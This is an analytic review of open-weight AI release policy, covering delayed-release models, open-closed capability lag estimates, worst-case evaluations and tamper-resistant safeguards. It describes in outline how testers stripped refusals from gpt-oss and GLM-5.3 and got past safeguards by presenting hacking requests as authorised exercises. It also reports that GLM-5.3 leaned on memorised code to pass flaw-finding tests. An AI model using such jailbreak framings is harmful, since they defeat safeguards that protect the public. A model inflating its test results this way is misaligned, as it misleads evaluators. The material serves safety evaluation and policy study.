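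That reversal explains the main finding that defenders benefit from having a better model than their attackers but gain little when both sides improve together. When both sides share a model, moving from GPT-4o to Mythos makes attacks more frequent and hardly changes the defender's welfare. Early access for the defender raises its welfare from −13.22 to −9.47 on the game's scale and reduces the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.26.

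For the step to Mythos, the best window lasts 24 rounds, or about 168 days, when there are two flaws to repair, and 12 rounds when there is one. Its length also depends on how much each week of delay costs the developer. Nobody knows that figure, so the researchers tried a range of costs and took their main value from the part of the range where a limited window is best. Early access remained the best choice across the costs they examined, but the results don't favor 168 days over the window lengths found at other costs.

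Five simulated security experts, all run on the language model GPT-5.1, estimated each step's probability of success from benchmark results. When the researchers varied these estimates within the experts' range of disagreement, early access was best in 80% to 95% of trials, depending on the pair of models. This tests how sensitive the result is to the estimates but not whether they are accurate, and the five experts may well share the mistakes of their underlying model.

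The game also assumes that adversaries have only the older model until the window closes, an assumption Commey drops. At Commey's baseline rate, adversaries would have a 35% chance of finding a substitute within 168 days, rising to 75% at a λ_S of 3. In the game, release means only that everyone can use the model. It doesn't include irreversible loss or a crowd of opportunistic misusers. The game therefore supports giving defenders early access but is little help in deciding whether to publish the weights afterward.

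### Which policy comes out best

Commey compares all four policies numerically, letting the window vary from zero to two years. With the baseline inputs, a window of 1.72 years scores best (−1.067), followed by safeguarded open weights (−1.112), controlled access (−1.459) and minimally restricted weights (−1.955). Commey warns against reading the 1.72 years as a recommendation, since it is close to the analysis's two-year limit. All the inputs are illustrative assumptions, and the lead over safeguarded weights is small.

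To see how much the result depends on those inputs, Commey repeated the comparison for 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, spread evenly over a range chosen for each input. Safeguarded open weights came out best in 43.6% of the combinations, the window in 31.3%, control in 18.3%, and minimal restriction in 6.8%. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, so the 43.6% is not the probability that safeguarded release is right for an actual model.

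The share of points at which each policy is best depends on how wide the ranges are. With narrower ranges around the same baseline, controlled access is best at 7.7% of the points. With wider ranges it is best at 32.3%, almost as often as safeguarded weights (33.4%). The share for minimally restricted weights rises from 0.5% with the narrower ranges to 10.6% with the wider ones. Every policy is best at some points in all three versions, so a reader who already favours one can find assumptions to support it.

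In this model, the result depends more on opportunistic misuse and the ordinary value of open access than on how quickly adversaries find substitutes, although the speed of substitution dominates public argument about open weights. Controlled access is best at 2.5% of the points in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse and at 38.2% in the highest quarter. Its share falls from 31.5% to 6.5% as the assumed benefits of openness grow, but only from 25.3% to 12.9% as adversaries find substitutes faster.

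Commey fixes the order of the four policies' benefits in advance. In the baseline, safeguarded open weights bring a yearly benefit of 0.34 and controlled access only 0.08. If all four policies brought 0.08 and everything else stayed the same, controlled access would rank first under Commey's equations. The baseline case for openness therefore depends at least as much on privacy, competition, local control and similar gains as on security.

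### Assumptions that could change the answer

Constant rates are convenient to assume, but substitutes often arrive more predictably. Suppose defenders work at a rate of 2.5 and a rival is known to be publishing an equivalent model in exactly nine months. A nine-month window then gives the defenders an 85% chance of finishing first. If the rival's model instead arrives at a constant rate that averages nine months, the same window gives them a 62% chance, because the adversary may get the model in the first few weeks. The formula may therefore undervalue a window that ends just before a known rival release.

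Commey also treats the two waiting times as independent, although a public release can supply adversaries and defenders on the same day. Allowing for this leaves the results on access time unchanged, since each depends on only one group's rate, but it changes the welfare scores because adversaries spend less time as the only group with the capability. If every substitute that reached defenders in the baseline reached adversaries at the same moment, the score for controlled access would improve from −1.459 to about −1.35. That is still worse than the scores for the window or safeguarded weights, so the independence assumption probably matters less than the benefits do.

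The size of the irreversible loss matters more. The baseline sets it at 0.38 for safeguarded weights, and even the widest range stops at 0.90. Uncontrolled amateur misuse at the baseline rate adds up to about 1.77 over time, so in the model, the permanent loss from release is a fraction of the harm from everyday misuse. A reader worried about an engineered pandemic would choose a far larger number. With a loss of 1.2 and the other inputs at their baseline values, controlled access becomes the best policy. Commey acknowledges that the model takes the harm from a catastrophe as an input, so it cannot settle disagreements about how large that harm would be.

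Delay lowers this loss only through discounting. A one-year window makes the loss count for 30% less, but the weights released at the end are just as dangerous. Part of the window's good score therefore comes from the high discount rate, and someone who cares about next year's victims as much as this year's should disregard that part.

The analysis's most serious omission is learning. It assumes that the developer knows all the rates, benefits and losses at the start, chooses a release date and keeps to it. One of the main reasons to wait is to find out whether the AI model is dangerous, so the analysis may undervalue delay whenever testing is informative.

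### Models in which waiting brings knowledge

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) centres on learning. In its model, each sector of the economy can adopt a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, some sectors that adopted the technology cannot give it up. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, and each month without one makes it less likely.

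Each year that passes without a disaster lowers the chance that a technology is disastrous. Suppose that chance starts at one in five, and that a disastrous technology takes two years on average to cause its disaster. After one year without a disaster, the chance has fallen to 13%, and after three years to about 5%. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that society should adopt the technology gradually, beginning with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and speeding up as confidence grows. They also find that faster improvement can justify slower adoption, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong.

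Acemoglu and Lensman's result does not apply directly to open weights. A government could allow a technology in schools before it allows it in power stations, but a developer cannot publish weights to schools alone. Adoption can be gradual while the model is hosted, but publishing the weights makes it available for every use at once. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns at the same pace however many people use the technology. But a model that stays in a laboratory may cause no harm simply because nobody has tried to misuse it.

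*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by waiting from learning by doing. Some dangers become apparent as time passes, and others only as more people use the technology. In their model, a firm decides how far to expand the technology and cannot later scale it back. The firm may know more than the regulator and may care less about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator best protects society against the worst case by capping expansion and adjusting the cap as new evidence arrives. The firm is free to expand more slowly than the cap allows.

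They also allow for a technology that becomes safer while people wait, for example because researchers develop a defence. A cap of the same kind is still the best policy, and time becomes valuable because people can use it both to learn about the danger and to reduce it. They assume that defences are at least as hard to develop once the technology is in wide use as they were before, which favours developing them before publication.

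Unlike the announced window in Commey's model, an adaptive cap changes with the evidence. If testers discover a serious danger in the fifth month of a six-month window, a developer that keeps its promise still publishes in the sixth. Under an adaptive cap, the regulator would hold the model back. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, among rules that offer the same worst-case protection, their adaptive cap is the only one the regulator never has reason to abandon halfway, at least when expansion happens in a limited number of steps.

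The proof requires a regulator that can enforce the cap, and the model contains only one firm. Because no rival can publish an equivalent AI model while the cap is in force, the regulator never has to consider whether waiting is still useful. In Commey's model, the answer depends on λ_S.

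## How soon comparable models become available elsewhere

Nobody can directly observe how fast a foreign agency or a criminal group finds a substitute for a restricted model. But when the substitute is another developer's open-weight model, its release date is public. Several groups have used these dates to estimate the open-closed lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. Most of their estimates for 2026 fall between two and seven months.

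### Measuring the lag

The basic way to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is to pick a test score and calculate the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several hard benchmarks. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, matching GPT-5.4, a closed model from 3.4 months earlier.

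The 3.4 months is a past lag. It doesn't show how long open models would need to match the score of 60 set by Claude Fable 5, the best closed model at the time. Someone deciding about a newly restricted model needs to know how long the current gap will last, and past lags are a poor guide to that if closed developers have just made an unusually large jump.

### Estimates for general ability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the leading model between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. For each day in the period, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. That day's lag is the number of days since then.

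"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results and counted an open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the average lag rises to six months. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when Moonshot published it on 20 April 2026, while Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind on the strict comparison, but the plausible ranges for the two scores overlap widely, so the models may count as equal under the looser rule. A reviewer who uses the looser rule will conclude sooner that an open model matches a restricted one.

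Epoch's older figures don't form a trend with this one. Özcan and colleagues cite its 2024 estimate of a 5 to 22 month lag, depending on the task. In October 2025 Epoch reported an average lag of three months since January 2023. That average covers most of the period leading up to the 2024 estimate, so much of the difference must come from the method.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figures. For each open model, it counts the days from the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high to the release of the open model's weights. Scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which keeps one scale across the years. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95. Kimi K3.1 Pro, published on 4 November 2026, was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so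 the lag had grown to 93 days. Measuring on the day of release gives the gap at its narrowest, whereas Epoch's daily average includes the time between releases.

Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, estimates in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. It uses data from the research group METR, which estimates the length of tasks, measured by how long they take skilled humans, that a model completes half the time. In Mozilla's fit, this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. The length for open models doubles every 3.9 months, and if both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months. That is hard to believe, and Mozilla calls its own calculation a simplified reproduction, so the fit is probably not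 much use for forecasting.

### Estimates for cyber skills

Open models may lag by a different amount on a dangerous skill than on general ability. The best data are on cyber skills. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested open and closed models since 2023, and its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026. AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

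The range reflects two kinds of test. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as reverse engineering a program or exploiting a website. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because AISI has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks.

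Epoch's October figure is at the long end of that range. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, then the leading open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI and Epoch use different tests, so the gap may not have widened since July. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, which compares models by task length, gives a lag of 5.7 months for the older GLM-5.

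Anthropic's staff describe a faster spread. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* at the end of September that models similar to Claude Mythos Preview had arrived, five months after Anthropic announced it. Anthropic is not neutral, because it sells closed models and competes with Z.AI. Barry's figure would place GLM-5.3 at the frontier of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. The two accounts could both be right if GLM-5.3 can build a complete exploit unaided, as Mythos Preview can, but less reliably.

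A general index can be a poor guide to a model's cyber skill. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's count, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tests. One test used 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but could not reach the hardest levels of exploitation.

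Other skills have been studied much less. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, on which open models trailed by about seven months. None of these estimates covers biological weapons, so a reviewer worried about those would have to measure the lag separately.

| Source | What it compares | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index, daily average | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the strict rule |
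| yaroslavvb | General index, GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task completed | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Visual reasoning | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber index, GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
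| Raschka | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | General index, best American open model | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

### Why the estimates may be wrong

The estimated lag between open and closed models can vary severalfold depending on the test. By Raschka's count, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was 71 days behind closed models when it came out in July 2024. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning programming tasks, and finds that the same model matched GPT-4 more than a year after GPT-4's release.

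The scoring rule can change whether open or closed models appear to be ahead. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) rescored a benchmark of defensive security work using a new metric. On the benchmark's first stage, the median open model had led the median closed one by 0.63 to 0.43, but under the new metric the median closed model led by 0.70 to 0.63. The best open and best closed models stayed within 0.04 of each other on every measure, so the reversal came from the more typical models in each group.

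Developers also tune their models to well-known tests. Epoch says open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because developers of open models work harder to raise public scores. This would make the measured lag too short. Models may also have seen a test's answers during training. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports on tests by the security firm Irregular, in which models looked for flaws deliberately added to open-source code. Code that GLM-5.3 had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models also used memorised code, so it is unclear whether this makes the measured lag too short or too long, but scores on such tests may overstate how well either kind of model would find flaws in unfamiliar software.

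Test conditions can matter more than the lag. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex could complete 3.1-hour tasks half the time. When the testers reran its failures with a budget of 10 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), that task length rose to 10.5 hours. By the paper's estimate, task length has recently doubled every 5.7 months, so the larger budget was worth about ten months of progress. An attacker with money to spend may therefore get more from an older open model than a low-budget test would suggest. AISI did little to bring out the full abilities of the open models it tested, and says it probably underestimated them slightly.

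Closed developers keep some of their best models private. Epoch can score only models with enough public results, and Raschka counts only models that the public can use. Both may therefore record too late a date for when a closed model first reached a given score, which would again make the lag look shorter than it is.

### Downloadable and usable

After an equal model is published, there is a second delay before people can use it, and its length depends on who they are. Moonshot recommends 64 accelerators for Kimi K3. Assuming each rents for $3 an hour, they would cost $192 an hour, or about $138,000 a month. A bank or an organised criminal group could pay that, but a volunteer who maintains a software library probably could not.

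Volunteers can still use the model if a company hosts it and charges per request. The company can then see what they ask, which may be unacceptable to someone working on confidential code. The company's ability to see requests should also deter an attacker who does not want to leave a record.

People who need to run a model on their own equipment have to accept a weaker one. Mozilla finds that the best open model that fits on a single server scores ten points below the top of the Intelligence Index, and the best for a single graphics processor scores 23 points below it. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card match the frontier within a year. Someone with one such card may therefore wait up to a year for a capability that someone with a cluster gets in four months.

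Lack of skill is another obstacle to using open models. Mozilla surveyed about 1,400 developers and found that open models reach production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Among respondents, 27% complained about infrastructure costs and 23% about the difficulty of deployment and hosting, while only 17% said the models performed too poorly. High benchmark scores also don't guarantee that a model can do useful work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, though they think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the tasks that businesses pay for.

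Open models are cheap to use for people who can get them working. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in each pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI used the developers' advertised prices, but according to Mozilla, DeepSeek has charged 2.3 to 4.6 times as much for output since 16 August. Even a fivefold increase would leave the $1.19 run under $6, so an attacker can afford many more failed attempts with DeepSeek's model than with Anthropic's.

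### Routes that do not wait for an open release

A capable adversary may not need anyone to publish an equivalent model. Commey lists other routes, which differ in speed and in what they require.

Theft is potentially the fastest way for a model of comparable ability to become available elsewhere. Someone who copies the weights has the restricted model itself, possibly before the developer has announced it, and can remove its safeguards. The thief still needs the hardware to run it, so this route suits states and rich criminal groups.

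Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, so it requires access to the original. A developer can largely prevent it by not offering a hosted service. A developer that serves millions of customers can't rule it out, but can make it harder by blocking suspicious accounts and hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning. A distilled model may acquire the original's skills unevenly, which The Decoder suggests as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak results on exploits.

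An intermediary sells access through accounts that the developer believes belong to legitimate customers. The buyer gets the full hosted model immediately and needs no special hardware. But the developer's filters still apply, and the developer can close the account if it notices the resale.

The open-closed lag is therefore roughly the longest wait that a state agency with its own computing cluster can expect, because other routes could only shorten it. For a small charity or a volunteer, the lag is closer to the shortest wait, because they also need time to get the model working. If everyone could get a comparable model only through an open release and could use it immediately, an average lag of four months would correspond to a substitution rate of 3 a year in Commey's model. That is more than three times the baseline rate for either adversaries or defenders. The adversaries' baseline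 rate may be too low for those with ample hardware, while the defenders' rate may be about right for people who must wait for a small model.

### A twelve-month restriction with a four-month lag

Suppose a developer announces a model in January, sells hosted access to it and withholds the weights for twelve months. With a four-month lag, another developer publishes an equally capable open-weight model in May. The restriction makes the capability harder to get for those four months. For the other eight months, anyone with enough hardware can download the second model. The public also loses less from the restriction during that time, since people can get most of the same benefits from the second model.

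If a model is restricted for twelve months, an equally capable open model would arrive before its release under every 2026 estimate in the table. It would arrive about ten months earlier given the 64-day lag that Raschka counted for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and five to six months earlier given Barry's figure for cyber skills. If the restriction lasts six months, the open model would arrive first under only some of the estimates. A single fixed period for all models would therefore be too long for some skills and too short for others.

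The lag is also measured from the day a closed model becomes publicly available, and a restricted model may be more capable than any of those. If it is three months ahead of the best publicly available closed model, and the lag is about four months, an equally capable open model would arrive about seven months after the restricted model was ready. A twelve-month restriction starting when the model was ready would therefore continue for about five months after the open model arrived.

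A reviewer would have to compare the hardware each model needs as well as what it can do. If an open model matches the restricted model's score but needs 64 accelerators, and the restricted model runs on a laptop, releasing the restricted model would still give the capability to many people for the first time.

Past lags would no longer predict future ones if the companies that publish the best open models, most of them Chinese, stopped doing so. On 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier, while the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Without the Chinese models, the lag would have been almost twice as long. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* notes that Alibaba offers its larger Qwen 4 model only through an API, and China's proposed export controls could lead other developers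 to do the same.

Chinese developers may also slow down while continuing to publish. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October, and that the US government tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Z.AI has reportedly postponed releases because it has fewer advanced chips. The article suggests that the lag could grow to nine months, although several leading Chinese laboratories deny that they owe their progress to distillation. This is a forecast, and Raschka's count in December did not yet show such a gap. If the lag did reach nine months, a twelve-month restriction would end only three months after a comparable open model appeared, and a six-month restriction would end before one appeared.

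## Testing what released weights could be made to do

Researchers mostly measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by testing the models as their developers released them. Anyone who downloads the weights can change the model, so these tests may understate what it could do after such changes. A review of a proposed release therefore needs a worst-case evaluation, which tests what the model can do after a capable adversary has removed its safeguards and trained it further.

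OpenAI's gpt-oss shows that testing only the unmodified model can be misleading. One biology test asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The version OpenAI intended to publish scored about zero, but only because it refused to answer. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, then trained the model further, and it beat the human expert baseline of roughly 20%.

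### The steps of a worst-case evaluation

Testers begin by specifying a threat. In biology, OpenAI's main concern is a novice who could make a known pathogen with a model's help. In hacking, it expects most catastrophic harm to come from skilled groups that use AI to attack more targets than their own staff could handle. A model that teaches beginners well may be no help to a professional, so the two threats need different tests.

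The testers then decide what skills, data and money to assume the adversary has. They need to report these assumptions, because a finding that a model is safe means little without them. Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data, and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. They also assumed that this adversary could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, which is reasonable because a group that could do so would not need anyone else's weights.

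Next, the testers remove the model's refusals and train it to be as good as possible at the dangerous task. Measuring the effect of each step separately is useful because training for a new skill takes money and expertise, while one person can strip out a model's refusals and share the result with everyone else.

Finally, the testers give the modified model the tools an attacker would use, such as a web browser, and measure how well it performs. They compare it with closed models and existing open models. Ideally, they would modify those open models in the same way.

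This process leaves the testers with a model more dangerous than the one under review. OpenAI did not publish the modified weights and described its methods only in outline. An outside reviewer would have to guard such a model at least as carefully as the developer guards the original.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues tested the larger gpt-oss model on biology and hacking. They trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, using the same software that OpenAI uses to train its reasoning models. Training the model to comply with unsafe requests brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general ability. For biology, they also trained it on specialised material and taught it to use a web browser better.

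The main closed model used for comparison was OpenAI's o3, in a version that did not refuse biology questions. OpenAI had judged o3 below "High" capability, the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The open-weight models used for comparison in biology were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Human expert baseline | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against open models |
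|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on biological knowledge | 80% | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Written answers on biological threats | About 20% | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Set by 12 experts with doctorates | Worse | Significantly better |
| Four outside tests by SecureBio | Not reported | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
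| Professional-level hacking puzzles | None | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | None | Both scored zero without hints | Not compared |

The further training helped much more in biology than in hacking. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Neither helped with hacking, because the original model never refused the hacking tests and rarely found anything useful online. After training on 264 puzzles, the model's score on the harder professional set rose by less than the margin of error.

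Repeated attempts might have made up for some of this weakness. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set. An attacker searching downloaded code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High capability in either field, even after OpenAI's best efforts to make it dangerous. OpenAI also found that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

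The comparison with open models is probably a little unfair to gpt-oss, because OpenAI didn't modify the other models. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models might have scored higher after the same training, which would have made the release look like even less of an advance. The estimate of what gpt-oss could do may be too low, though, because Wallace and colleagues had fairly little specialised data and gave the model only basic tools. They add that an attacker might do better by first teaching the model the biology that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data.

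When OpenAI published gpt-oss, it was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The comparison with o3 therefore showed that gpt-oss was less capable than a model OpenAI considered acceptable, but not how far it was from the most capable system of the day.

### How much refusals hide

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define the safety gap as the difference between a model's dangerous capabilities with its safeguards intact and with them removed. They published software for measuring it and tested models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, on biology, chemistry and hacking. The gap was wider in larger models.

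A large model's refusals may conceal a great deal of dangerous knowledge, most of which a small model lacks, so a developer cannot test a small member of a model family and assume that the largest is equally safe to publish. The finding also suggests that refusal scores become a worse guide to the risk of release as models become more capable.

### Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3

Z.AI published no results showing whether GLM-5.3's safeguards would survive modification. Anthropic tested this in September 2026. As a competitor, it benefits if customers and governments come to see open weights as dangerous.

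*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 refused a plainly malicious request for help with hacking. When testers presented the request as part of an authorised security exercise, the model helped in 64% of trials, and a second simple technique raised this to 92%. A copy that Anthropic had modified to remove its refusals helped every time. On two of three sets of harmful requests, the modification cut the refusal rate from over 90% to about 3% and 2%, while the model's general scientific ability stayed much the same.

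The 64% figure is the hardest to interpret, because real security testers also explain that they have permission, and Z.AI had trained GLM-5.3 to help with legitimate defensive work. A model that refused all such requests would be of little use to these testers. The result for the modified copy is more relevant to a release decision, because it doesn't depend on which requests a developer trains the model to refuse.

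In Anthropic's report, Fasano and colleagues say that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. This fairly compares the products people can use today. But nobody outside Anthropic can modify Claude's weights, so the comparison doesn't show that Claude's trained refusals would last longer than GLM-5.3's if Anthropic published those weights.

Other developers released modified versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch, according to Kumari. Commey's model assumes that default safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, but the true figure may be much lower if amateurs can download an already modified copy.

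Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, the set of Chrome flaws that American and British government testers had used on Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 built a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded in none.

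Scores on ExploitBench depend heavily on how testers count success. Z.AI reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, though Baptista and Chen noted for Reuters in August that nobody had independently verified the company's results. Anthropic, counting complete exploits, got 12%. The two figures may both be right, because the benchmark's score appears to give credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 scored 32% in CAISI's figures, yet *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in the joint American and British tests the model never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice. Reviewers worried about complete attacks should therefore ask how many exploits were completed.

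GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview but still trailed the best closed models. In the joint tests, the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, ran code of their choice on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, which would be about 5 of 41. The testers may have used different settings and definitions of success, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Z.AI's own figures also put GLM-5.3 well behind Claude Mythos 5, which scored 78.0% on ExploitBench.

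CAISI, which is independent of Anthropic but not of the US government, published an assessment on 17 September. Kumari reports that the assessment called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet and placed it about four months behind the American frontier. This supports Anthropic's account of the model's abilities. The exact rates at which testers got past the model's safeguards come only from Anthropic, although anyone with enough hardware could check the result for the modified version.

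### Test scores and help in the real world

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) points out that leading models beat experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, but these tests don't show whether a beginner can ask a model the right questions or carry out its answers by hand. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a model would help someone do biology. Earlier laboratory studies were short or had ten participants or fewer.

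In a randomised trial, 153 novices attempted a series of tasks in a real laboratory, some with help from language models and others with only the internet. In the language-model group, 5.2% completed the full series, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. If the groups were roughly equal in size, four people finished with language models and five without.

The trial is good evidence that a model can do very well on written tests without turning most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but much weaker evidence that models give no help. So few people finished that a rough calculation from those counts is compatible with language models cutting the completion rate by three quarters or nearly tripling it. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it cannot show what a novice could do with the models of late 2026.

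In hacking, test scores are probably closer to real-world results because the whole attack takes place on a computer. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a researcher gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, and the model combined them into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of the researcher's time and eight hours of the model's, and cost $20.40. The experiment shows that the model can save an expert a lot of work, but the researcher was a professional and there was no comparison group, so its value to a beginner is unclear.

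Reviewers could therefore reasonably treat a poor score as reassuring if the testers had tried hard to raise it, and a high score as a reason for further tests with real people. Trials like the one in biology are too slow to repeat for every model, but developers and governments could run one for each generation of models and share the results.

### Safeguards that might survive release

If a developer could build a safeguard that survived modification, the worst-case result might be low enough to publish the weights early. Researchers have tried to achieve this property, called tamper resistance, by training a finished model to resist changes and by controlling what the model learns in the first place.

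Training models to resist tampering has a poor record. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented a training method as the first to withstand the paper's own rigorous attacks. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) recounts that other researchers soon found the method was weak against fine-tuning and made models less fluent and less capable at unrelated tasks. It also reports that attackers could consistently undo the techniques then available within several hundred steps of further training, and often far fewer.

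Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) observe in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that many newer defences have a different weakness, because they assume an attacker must teach the model something harmful. An ordinary model has already learned much of this material, so an attacker may only need to draw it out. On three standard sets of harmful requests, attacks that involved no fine-tuning raised the success rate against protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. These attacks were well known, but nobody had systematically tried them against these defences.

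O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training data. They searched the data for documents containing at least two terms from a list of terms linked to biological threats. The stricter version of their filter removed all of these documents, about 8% of the main training data. A milder version used a second program to check the flagged documents from the last phase of training and keep the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

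They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about weapons-related biology. They remained resistant through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times what the safeguards added to finished models could withstand.

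These results are the most encouraging in the field, but the attack was cheap. By a common rule of thumb for training costs, fine-tuning a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens takes about nine hours on one modern accelerator, or roughly $30 at a rent of $3 an hour. The same fine-tuning would cost about $3,000 for a model a hundred times larger. The adversary that OpenAI imagined could spend several hundred times that amount. Collecting so much relevant text may be harder than paying for the computing, so judging the defence by these costs could understate its value, but it cannot be relied on to stop a well-funded group.

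Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information supplied to it later, for example by a search tool. Adding a second safeguard that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text helped. But no combination of safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that used both further training and a search tool.

OpenAI's experience suggests that partial filtering achieves little. It filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. They expected gpt-oss to do worse on biology, but the two performed much the same. gpt-oss may have learned enough from the half that remained. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

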